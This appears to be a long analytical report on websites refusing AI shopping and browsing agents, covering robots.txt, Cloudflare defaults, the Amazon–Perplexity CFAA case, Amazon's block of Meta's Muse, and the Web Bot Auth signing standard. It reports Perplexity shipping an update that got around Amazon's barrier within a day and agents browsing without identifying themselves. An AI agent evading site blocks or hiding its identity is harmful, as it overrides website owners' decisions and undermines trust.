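When a website refuses an agent, the agent's user may get a bad answer. Chen and colleagues gave six open-weight models 38 block pages in place of the real ones and asked about the sites. A judge model found that the answers differed materially from those based on the real pages, at a rate 83 to 100 percentage points higher than between two ordinary visits.

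### Written rules and actual refusals

A site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether the site will serve an agent. Only 7% of popular sites use the file to forbid on-demand fetchers, and 62% of those sites serve them anyway. Sites whose robots.txt did not forbid on-demand fetchers accounted for 88% of the refusals those fetchers received.

Earlier work found the same gap for crawlers. Chen and colleagues note that *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Enze Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had observed silent refusals of Anthropic's crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested news sites by changing only the user-agent string, and found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot. The misinformation sites write fewer rules about AI in robots.txt, so counting only written rules would have made them look considerably more open than they were. The rate for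 reputable sites is close to the 28.0% that Chen and colleagues later found for training crawlers at popular news sites, which is some reassurance about both measurements.

Part of the gap may reflect a limit of robots.txt rather than bad faith. Because robots.txt identifies agents only by name, an owner cannot use it to admit ChatGPT-User only when it connects from OpenAI's addresses. A site that welcomes the real ChatGPT but blocks impostors has to enforce that rule elsewhere, usually at its CDN, and its robots.txt will correctly show ChatGPT as welcome.

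Some refusals are probably accidents. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) gives rules for spotting them in start-ups' robots.txt files. One sign is a contradiction, where the file blocks an on-demand fetcher but also permits use for search. Another is a rule that is too broad. An owner may block several training crawlers by name and also block every program the file does not name, including on-demand fetchers. The paper has a separate category for rules that Cloudflare wrote into the file, since the owner may never have chosen them.

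The refusals that Chen and colleagues measured also look indiscriminate. Of the 1,522 popular sites that refused at least one of eight AI names, 726 refused all eight, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers. Very few owners seem to have singled out agents. Many apparently refused AI or bots in general, or left the decision to their CDN.

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow the file for ChatGPT-User, its on-demand fetcher, reasoning that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling. Two months later, Anthropic committed to following the file for its own fetcher, which helps explain why Claude declined to fetch some of the pages in the test.

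Cloudflare has tried to make websites' written rules match what they block. Its *Say it once* (2026) introduced a tool that writes robots.txt from the owner's settings for search, agents and training. According to PPC Land, some crawlers had treated a mismatch between the file and the site's blocks as a reason to ignore the file. The tool is on by default for new customers, but it copies only settings for whole categories, so a custom rule, such as one against impostors, will not appear in the file.

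### The default that Cloudflare announced for 15 September

Because so many refusals pass through two CDNs, a new default at one of them could change refusal rates faster than thousands of separate decisions by site owners. Cloudflare announced such a default on 1 July 2026. Lee and Becker wrote that from 15 September it would block agents and training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on pages with advertisements at every domain new to its network. They reasoned that an advertisement is a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page. Lacsina reported in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* that the plan also covered existing free customers who had not changed their settings.

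This would not have been a demand for authentication, because it would have stopped agents with perfect proof of their operators as well.

Cloudflare probably dropped the block on agents before the date arrived. According to PPC Land's account of the company's 21 August announcement, new customers would start with no blocks. If they said that their site earned money from ads, Cloudflare would set a preference against AI training, but nothing against agents.

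Sources conflict on whether the September block began. The same PPC Land article still lists it as due to begin. Lacsina reported on the morning of 15 September that it was starting, but that report appeared before Cloudflare's own announcement that day, and its description matches the July plan. In October, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) mentioned that one large network "now blocks" agents in this way, but only in passing, in a review of earlier work. Neither Lacsina nor the paper reports a test of a new Cloudflare account, which would settle the question.

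The refusal rates from late October also fit a cancelled default better than an active one, at least for free customers. Among less popular sites behind Cloudflare, where free accounts are presumably common, 25% refused OpenAI's training crawler and 9% refused ChatGPT-User. Less popular entertainment sites, many of which probably depend on advertising, refused training crawlers 19.5% of the time and on-demand fetchers 5.4% of the time. The rate for on-demand fetchers should have been much higher if Cloudflare had begun blocking both kinds of bot on the advertising pages of every free account with unchanged settings. The rates are little help for new domains, because the sample would have included few sites that joined after 15 September.

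Cloudflare did introduce a way that day for site owners to refuse AI training without disappearing from search, described in *Have it both ways* (2026). Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and the July plan would have shut those crawlers out wherever an owner blocked training. Rijo reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare block training, so the change mattered to many customers. Owners can now publish a no-training preference and let the three crawlers keep indexing their pages, or choose a stricter setting that blocks the crawlers completely. As before, owners can allow agents, block them on pages with advertisements or block them everywhere.

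Cloudflare thus retreated from its plan for search crawlers and, most likely, from its plan for agents too. Both plans would have kept visitors or their agents away from customers' websites without the customers asking for it. A CDN sells its services to website owners, so it has reason to be careful with such defaults. A sudden general block on agents is therefore less likely than its technical ease would suggest.

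On 1 July itself, Cloudflare also stopped admitting every verified bot by default. Lee and Becker explain that verification now only makes a bot eligible for admission, and that a verified agent gets in where the site's settings allow agents.

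## May a site turn away an agent its customer sent?

Amazon does not want other companies' shopping agents in its store. In November 2025 it sued over one of them, the Assistant, an optional feature of Perplexity's Comet web browser. A customer could ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through her own account. The case has produced the first US appeals court ruling on whether an agent like this breaks the law against hacking. So far, the answer depends on which computer contacts Amazon.

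### Amazon's two demands

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it, which Amazon considered a disguise. But because Amazon had already refused permission, identifying the Assistant would only have led Amazon to turn it away sooner.

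PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the rest of Amazon's allegations. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and then sued.

*Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud Abuse Act* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes the complaint, in which Amazon demands that Perplexity be open about its agent when the agent uses the store, and that it respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customers' accounts. Authentication could satisfy the first demand. The second is a matter of permission, and Amazon could identify the agent and still forbid it from doing anything in those accounts.

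According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that easier shopping would mean more sales and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads. Perplexity also said that customers' login details stayed on their own machines. Amazon was meanwhile developing its own agents, including Buy For Me, which buys from other brands' websites for people using Amazon's app.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until the case is decided. She thought it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given hers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the appeals court paused it that day (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI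 Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that it never took effect, although some later reports say it kept Comet out.

### Who "accesses" Amazon?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. To win a civil claim under the part Amazon used, a company must show that someone intentionally accessed its computer without authorization, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on how the court interpreted "accessed".

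At the hearing in June, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. If the judges had accepted that comparison, Amazon might well have won.

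The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Perplexity on 4 August without choosing between the comparisons. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts the three judges relied on. When a customer asks for a product, the browser on her computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Her browser carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never exchange data with Amazon's.

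The judges applied two points about the statute to those facts. First, they took from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* that accessing a computer means entering it. Second, the statute punishes "whoever" does so, meaning a person, which in law can be a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity could be, but its servers never entered Amazon's, so the one who accesses Amazon must be the customer.

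Because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, the appeals court did not need to decide whether the customer's permission was enough or Perplexity also needed Amazon's. Chesney had sided with Amazon on that question, and the court lifted her order without giving a different answer.

Two earlier cases show how fine the distinction is. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable when its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more, since it tells the browser what to do, but the judges still grouped it with the extension because the user's computer made the contact.

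They also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make criminals of customers who used an AI browser to shop. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for much the same reason as the federal one.

An injunction also requires evidence of harm, and Amazon offered little. According to Cooley, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them either. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges also said a ban would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

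FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September.

In its new complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradict something Perplexity told the judges. If that statement was about whether those servers contact Amazon's, Amazon is challenging the fact that decided the appeal. But the judges had found their description of the technology consistent with what both companies said, so Amazon would also have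 to explain why it did not object earlier. The dispute was still unresolved at the start of November, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the technology site Engadget.

### What a website can still do

The ruling lifted the court order that Amazon had won against Perplexity in March, but it did not give agents a right to enter sites. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon may still try to detect the Assistant and block it.

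Blocking the agent may be hard. If Amazon's account is right, its first barrier lasted less than a day. On the court's reasoning, getting around a barrier would not obviously make Perplexity liable under the CFAA, because the customer's computer would still be the one accessing the site. A website in Amazon's position therefore depends on recognising an agent whose maker has a strong reason to hide it.

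A site can also try to keep agents out by contract. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray points to *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling in 2022. Later that year it lost on contract grounds, agreeing to pay $500,000 and accept a permanent ban. However, hiQ had broken its own agreement with LinkedIn, whereas the most obvious party to the contract when an agent shops through a customer's account is the customer.

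So Amazon's simplest contract claim may be against its own customers, the people it least wants to sue. It could close their accounts instead, but would lose their purchases. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, sees problems either way. If terms of service become easy to enforce against users, people could get into legal trouble for failing to check whether each site allows their software. If they are hard to enforce, a website may state its wishes clearly and still have no legal recourse when users ignore them. Ropes & Gray mentions other possible claims against the agent's maker, such as unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, in this case the site's servers).

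The ruling helps hosted agents least. Cooley warns that a company may be "accessing" a website if its own servers contact the site or if it has more control over what the agent does. Muse normally runs on Meta's servers, so Meta looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity does. But when Muse works through a user's Mac and internet connection, it may get the same protection as Comet, even though the purchase would be identical, to the shop, to one made from Meta's servers.

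Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does, and to hold it responsible once its role passes some undefined point. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and, as he understands it, relayed their requests through many network addresses. The reasoning in the Perplexity case leaves it unclear whether Ticketmaster should have sued RMG or the brokers.

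The law firms Ropes & Gray and Cooley already advise agent makers that, given the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA, designs in which the user's device contacts the website carry less legal risk. This advice works against authentication because it favours local agents like Comet's Assistant over hosted ones, which are easier to identify because their operators can more easily sign their requests.

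### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, without waiting for a court to rule. The block began on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the agent. People who had sent Muse shopping saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to.

Constantin collects Amazon's reasons from several news reports. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of the store's pages, so that shoppers saw products chosen without regard to their history. A spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should operate openly and accept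 a restaurant's decision not to take part.

When Meta launched Muse, it had said that the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. That may answer the complaint that Muse sees passwords, but not the complaint that Meta stores them. Meta did not initially respond to reporters about the block. By October, its position was that "turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*).

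Both companies have a point about the customer. She chose Muse and presumably wanted the goods, but she also chose Amazon, and people don't usually accuse a restaurant that refuses delivery apps of turning away diners. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery company takes orders in its own name and puts its own courier between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Muse, from Amazon's side, uses the customer's account as she would.

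Amazon was right that Muse did not identify itself, at least in the browser sessions that Loosemore later recorded. About three weeks after the block, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, which removed part of that objection. Amazon was still among the sites Muse could not use in mid-October, but this is only weak evidence that a signature would make no difference, because Meta had signed relatively few requests by then. Amazon's demand that Meta remove it from Muse is better evidence, because Amazon did not offer to let Muse stay if it identified itself.

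### The refusals of October

Other sites soon turned Muse away, and other agents were blocked too, according to a report by the technology site The Verge that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed that they were blocking agents from customers' accounts for security reasons. Users reported that Amazon had also shut out OpenAI's dots, xAI's Grok and an agent called Instinct, and that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped serving some agents.

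The Verge reported that Delta Air Lines prevented agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, however, Delta said only that it had no integration for bookings by outside agents, and did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any. In November, United Airlines banned AI bots from booking flights, citing the risk that they would expose personal information or buy something by mistake, according to Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026).

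Some refusals were accidental. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy are among the retailers that agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, but Walmart's checks still stopped it. Walmart said it had not designed the checks to block AI assistants. Owen also mentions users' reports that Google had restricted accounts used with Muse because the activity looked suspicious. Proof of identity should help a great deal in cases like Walmart's, where the shop wants to admit the agent but its defences fail to recognise it.

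These examples show that large companies were refusing agents for bookings, purchases and account access by late 2026. They do not show how common such refusals were, because journalists looked for blocks and users complain more when an agent fails than when it works. The surveys of refusal rates do not measure these refusals either, because they covered pages that anyone can read.

### Would proof of identity satisfy them?

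The companies' reasons fall into four groups, which often overlap.

| Reason for refusing | Companies that give it or may have it | Would proof of the operator be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | JPMorgan Chase, Schwab, United, Amazon | Sometimes |
| Load on servers | Sites with heavy automated traffic | Usually |
| Lost advertising and other income | Yelp, Amazon, United | No |
| Control of the customer | Amazon | No |

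Security is the reason companies give most often. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected that some agents use shared login details and read the screen to move money, according to InternetUA. He warned that customers who hand over their details might be liable for what the agent does. If Meta proved that it runs the agent, the bank would know whom to call after a mistaken transfer, but an agent that has the customer's password could still do just as much damage. To limit that damage, the bank needs delegation, such as permission to view a balance but not to send money. United's fear of unintended purchases is similar, since an agent that proves who runs it can still book the wrong flight.

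Load is easier to deal with. A site that knows which operator sent each request can set a limit for each operator and slow down only those that exceed it. *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, a June 2026 Techdirt essay by Tori Noble, defends automated access but acknowledges that AI bots can slow websites or take them offline. Overloading is mainly a problem with crawlers. An agent buying one pair of shoes replaces a visit its user would have made, though it may open more pages than she would. In the reports, none of the companies named above gives load as its reason for refusing agents.

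Agents could cost companies a lot of revenue from advertising and add-ons. Tunguz (2026), in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, estimates that ads, upgrades, travel insurance and extended warranties bring in 12–20% of revenue at companies such as United and Amazon, and 100–127% of operating profit. A share above 100% means that the rest of the business would lose money without them. These are a venture capitalist's rough figures, and they are an upper limit on what agents could cost these companies, because an agent can still buy a seat upgrade if its user wants one. But it is probably much less likely than a person to buy one just because the airline offered it at the right moment.

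Advertising alone does not explain Amazon's position, since Walmart also sells advertising in its online shop and still made a deal with Meta. Amazon may have more to lose because so many people begin their shopping there, and an agent that compares shops before buying would weaken that habit. This motive of control fits Amazon's complaint about personalisation and the existence of Buy For Me. Where customers start matters less to Shopify, which supplies software to shops and profits when they sell more, and it has opened its network of shops to agents.

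A company concerned with money or control has no reason to admit an agent just because it proves who runs it. Proof can even make refusal easier, because a site can block a signed agent without risking blocking a person by mistake. Perplexity was in this position when Amazon asked it to identify its agent with a user-agent string.

A company that refuses agents for commercial reasons may come to require authentication once it starts making exceptions. Yelp has to tell paying agents from the rest, and Walmart has to tell Muse from a bot that is trying stolen cards. eBay's rules forbid unauthorised agents that buy for people, and "authorised" could come to mean a short list of partners, each with a way to prove its identity. An agent would then need both a deal and proof of identity to be let in.

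Only some of the refusals therefore count as distrust of unauthenticated agents. The accidental blocks at Walmart do, but Amazon's block does not, because Amazon has shown no sign that it would treat an authenticated Muse better. JPMorgan is in between, because it objects to the way agents log in and might accept another way.

### The Doubao phone

In an earlier dispute in China, there was little doubt about who made the agent. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of an assistant based on its Doubao chatbot and built into a phone made by ZTE. The assistant could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps, for example to compare prices in several shops and place an order.

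Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out or refusing to let them in. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay reportedly restricted the assistant too. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have set off existing security checks. ByteDance switched off the assistant's use of WeChat, then limited what it could do in banking apps, payment apps and some games.

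ByteDance had advertised the assistant and the phone by name, so Tencent would have learned little from a signature. Security was a plausible reason to object, because software that can read the screen and press any button in a payment app can do serious harm if someone tricks it. The companies were also competitors. Alibaba connected its own Qwen assistant to Taobao and Alipay in January 2026. Amazon similarly offers Buy For Me while it blocks Muse. In both countries, companies that refused a rival's agent had their own to promote, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal was about safety.

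### Laws on disclosure and access

A law could change this by requiring agents to identify themselves or websites to let them in. Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people from being fooled by a machine. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, which hardly describes a customer's own account that an agent uses occasionally. The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI, but Muse deals with a server when it fills in a form on Amazon.

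A narrower American law, the BOTS Act of 2016, bans getting around the controls ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It would apply to an agent that did this, even if the agent identified itself. Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in federal and state laws written for AI agents.

Laws that make websites admit agents are just as limited. US antitrust law rarely forces even a dominant company to deal with a rival. Europe requires banks to open customers' payment accounts to licensed outside services, but has no equivalent rule for shops. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms, covers Amazon's marketplace. It gives users, and outside companies they authorise, continuous access to the data those users generate there. A customer could therefore let an agent's operator collect her order history, but that duty does not oblige Amazon to accept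 an order from the agent.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can set rules of conduct for companies it designates as having "strategic market status". Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google, but not Amazon's store.

General competition law may go further. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Meta is on the opposite side in its current argument with Amazon. The Italian order was temporary and concerned chatbots that talk to WhatsApp's users, so it does not show that a shop must serve outside agents.

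A ruling by the EU's highest court in February 2025 may be more useful to agents. Google had refused to make an Italian app for electric-car drivers work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company can abuse its position by such a refusal if it built the platform for others as well as itself. An agent's operator could argue that Amazon built its marketplace for others too, since outside sellers use it. Amazon could answer that it opened the marketplace to sellers, not to software that buys for customers. The operator would also have to show that Amazon is dominant.

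Even then, the court allowed a company to refuse when an app would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Amazon could use that exception most easily against an agent whose operator it could not identify. If European law ever forced large platforms to admit outside agents, they would probably demand authentication.

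## How can an agent prove who runs it?

Walmart wants to let Muse shop, and Yelp wants to admit only agents that pay. Both need to recognise an agent by something an impostor cannot copy. A shared password would work for one partnership, but an operator would have to agree on a different one with every website its agent might visit. Lists of IP addresses miss agents that connect through household internet, as Muse often does.

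The leading alternative is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard in which an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key. The current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is dated 1 September. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google.

### Signing without sharing a secret

A public-key signature depends on a pair of linked numbers, the private key and the public key. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. To sign a message, the operator's software computes a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but they cannot feasibly work out the private key or sign messages as the operator. A password is weaker because a website that checks it usually receives it and could misuse it. The signature check also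 fails if even one character of the message changes.

### From key pair to verified request

Web Bot Auth applies this idea to web requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from 2024 for signing parts of a request. The process has five steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* shows how to do this with a single command in OpenSSL, a free program.
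2. The operator publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, on its own web domain. The file always has the same path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so any website that knows the domain can find it.
3. The agent signs chosen parts of each request and adds three headers, which give the operator's domain, the list of signed parts and the signature.
4. The website fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the key that the request specifies. It then checks the signature and the expiry time.
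5. The website decides whether to serve the request.

The fetch in the fourth step can slow down an agent's first visit. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly could serve the page first, check the signature afterwards and penalise an impostor on later requests. This would be fine for showing a menu but not for taking a payment.

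When a website can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than forged, and leaving it to the site's usual bot management.

The website must also record which domain each key came from. Otherwise, an impostor could publish a key on its own domain, wait for the website to store it, and then sign a request with that key while claiming to be from Meta's domain. A website that looked up only the key would attribute the request to Meta, and Meta could not detect or stop this.

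A website can do this checking itself or leave it to its CDN. Akamai checks signatures on its own servers and lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. Engineers at the ticket marketplace SeatGeek wrote their own code to check ChatGPT's signatures, and they list several small mistakes that make a genuine signature fail, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. A restaurant is unlikely to write such code, so CDNs will probably do most of the checking.

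Signing also lets an agent keep its browser's ordinary name. An agent that runs in Chrome may need to call itself Chrome so that pages display properly, and many websites block requests that carry an AI's name. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison found that a request from ChatGPT's agent had Chrome's user-agent string and a signature that pointed to ChatGPT's domain.

### A sample request

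The request below is for the table page of a restaurant's website. It follows the format in Meunier and Major's draft, but the addresses, times and codes are invented.

```
GET /tables HTTP/1.1
Host: restaurant.example
Signature-Agent: visit="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: visit=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="visit");
                 keyid="k7Qm2x...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth";
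                 created=1790000000;
                 expires=1790010800
Signature: visit=:dGFibGUg...:
```

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | Lists what the agent signed, with the details needed to check it |
| "@authority" | Puts the website's name, restaurant.example, among the signed parts |
| "signature-agent" | Puts the operator's domain among the signed parts, so that nobody can replace it |
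| created, expires | Give the start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since the beginning of 1970 |
| keyid | Picks out one of the operator's keys by a code computed from the key itself |
| tag | Marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | Contains the signature itself |

The label "visit" links the three headers, so one request can carry several signatures under different labels.

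### Copied requests

A valid signature stays valid when copied, so anyone who obtains a signed request could send it again, which is known as a replay. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a stranger on the network could not easily read the request, but a dishonest proxy or a leaked server log could expose it.

Expiry limits how long a copied signature works. The sample signature lasts three hours (10,800 seconds), and a website that checks the time will reject it after that. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison captured was valid for exactly one hour. The copy also won't work on any other restaurant's website, because the signature covers the website's name.

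Until the sample signature expires, though, a thief could attach it to a request for any other page on the restaurant's website, or to a form submission, because it covers only the two domains. Meunier and Major therefore say that agents should also sign the path and the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting a form. ChatGPT's agent signed both.

Even those additions don't protect the contents of a form. To do that, the agent must also compute and sign a digest, a short code that changes if the contents change. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A booking agent ought to include it, because otherwise someone who copied the headers from a booking for four could reuse them on a booking for forty.

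A website can prevent replays altogether with a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once. ChatGPT's request included one. But the website has to record every nonce it sees and share that record among its servers, which the draft does not require.

Signature expiry offers no protection if someone steals the private key, because the thief can keep signing new requests. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory, but websites will keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the directory expire. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, a copy lasts a day.

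### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a private key signed the listed parts of the request, and that the matching public key appears at a particular web address. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

The website has to work out the operator from the address. This is easy for ChatGPT's domain, which clearly belongs to OpenAI. The website learns much less from an unfamiliar start-up's domain, but it can at least recognise the same agent when it returns. Meunier and Major give this continuity as their first objective.

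Signatures work better for rewarding good conduct than for punishing bad conduct. An operator whose agent has built up a good record has a reason to keep signing, but one with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again for the price of a new one. The protocol is not designed to prevent this.

The user remains unknown, and proof of her identity and consent would have to come from a separate system.

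Meunier and Major also warn against tying a key to one person, because websites could use it to track her. A hosted agent avoids this problem because all its users can share the company's keys, but a local agent such as OpenClaw has no such easy solution. If each user had her own key, it would identify her to every website her agent visited. If every copy of the software contained the same private key, anyone could extract it and impersonate the other copies.

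A hosted browser's signature may identify only the browser's supplier, as with Browserbase. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* describes how AgentCore Browser, a hosted browser from Amazon's cloud business, signs its requests. The signature currently identifies Amazon's service rather than the customer whose agent is using it. AWS intends to give customers their own keys once the standard is final.

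The draft already allows for this by letting the agent and the browser company each sign the request. The company's signature can also cover the agent's, which records that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. A start-up that uses Browserbase could then identify itself alongside Browserbase. The website still could not tell from the signatures whether the start-up had authorised Browserbase to act for it.

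Meunier and Major write that a website can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a program. In their view, the standard gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests worse. But it does let a website demand a signature, by answering an unsigned request with an error and asking the visitor to sign and try again.

### Is there an AI model behind the signature?

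Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, argue that authentication cannot show that a language model is taking part in a visit, because an ordinary script can use an agent's key. For example, an operator might register an agent and then use its identity for a simple program that submits thousands of junk bookings.

Xu and Li of Nankai University in China propose a reverse CAPTCHA, which language models should pass and simple programs should fail. The website generates a report of about 800 words from made-up facts and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with median times of one to six seconds. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

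The script's 21% success rate is a problem because the script took only about three thousandths of a second per question. If the website allowed repeated attempts, the script would need about five on average to pass. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple programs can solve, but an attacker could write a better program. They acknowledge that an attacker could also use a language model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards.

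They also tried to tell people, scripts and agents apart by behaviour alone on a test shopping site. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and all their mistakes mixed up scripts and agents. The study had only 12 human participants and nine automated set-ups, so the result mainly justifies running a larger study. The scoring system they propose gives full marks to any client with a verified agent declaration, which a script could also present.

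Many websites have little reason to care whether a request comes from a model or a simple script. A restaurant should be just as happy to take a booking for four real diners from either. The distinction matters more to services with limited capacity, which might rely on the cost of running a model to discourage junk requests.

### A working group behind schedule

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025, according to Lee. On 23 October the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group. The group is chartered to standardise how automated clients authenticate themselves to websites that mainly serve people, according to the IETF's *WG Action* (2025). These clients include crawlers for search, archiving and AI training, as well as agents that act for users.

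The charter excludes several things that a website deciding whom to admit might want:

- proof of the agent's user
- ratings of a bot's reputation
- a standard vocabulary for what a bot intends to do
- ways to detect bots that choose not to take part.

It also excludes APIs, so the group's work would not cover Muse's use of the WhenIsBins API. Because reputation is out of scope, each CDN and website will decide which signed agents to trust.

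The group planned to send two standards to the IETF's steering group for approval in April 2026, one for authentication and one for giving websites more information about a bot. A guide to running the system, due in August, would also address effects on the openness of the web.

The group missed the April date. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and had not yet sent it to the steering group. The proposal for describing bots, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), was still an individual draft at that point. The August guide seems to have slipped too, since the July meeting's agenda listed no such document, only a draft on best practices for crawlers, to be discussed if time allowed.

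The delay was partly due to disagreement over whether the group was solving the right problem. When it met in Montréal twelve days after it was formed, several engineers asked it to define the uses first (IETF minutes, 2025). The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to go back over the background. One of them, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

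Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, checking what price an anonymous shopper would see. The check would not work if the bot had to identify itself. Gillmor also predicted that if websites and hidden bots kept trying to outwit each other despite the standard, it would mainly give well-resourced companies a fast lane. Eric Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and thought the group should concentrate on bots that generate heavy traffic. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. Meunier accepted that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said it was also meant to win bots fair access to the internet.

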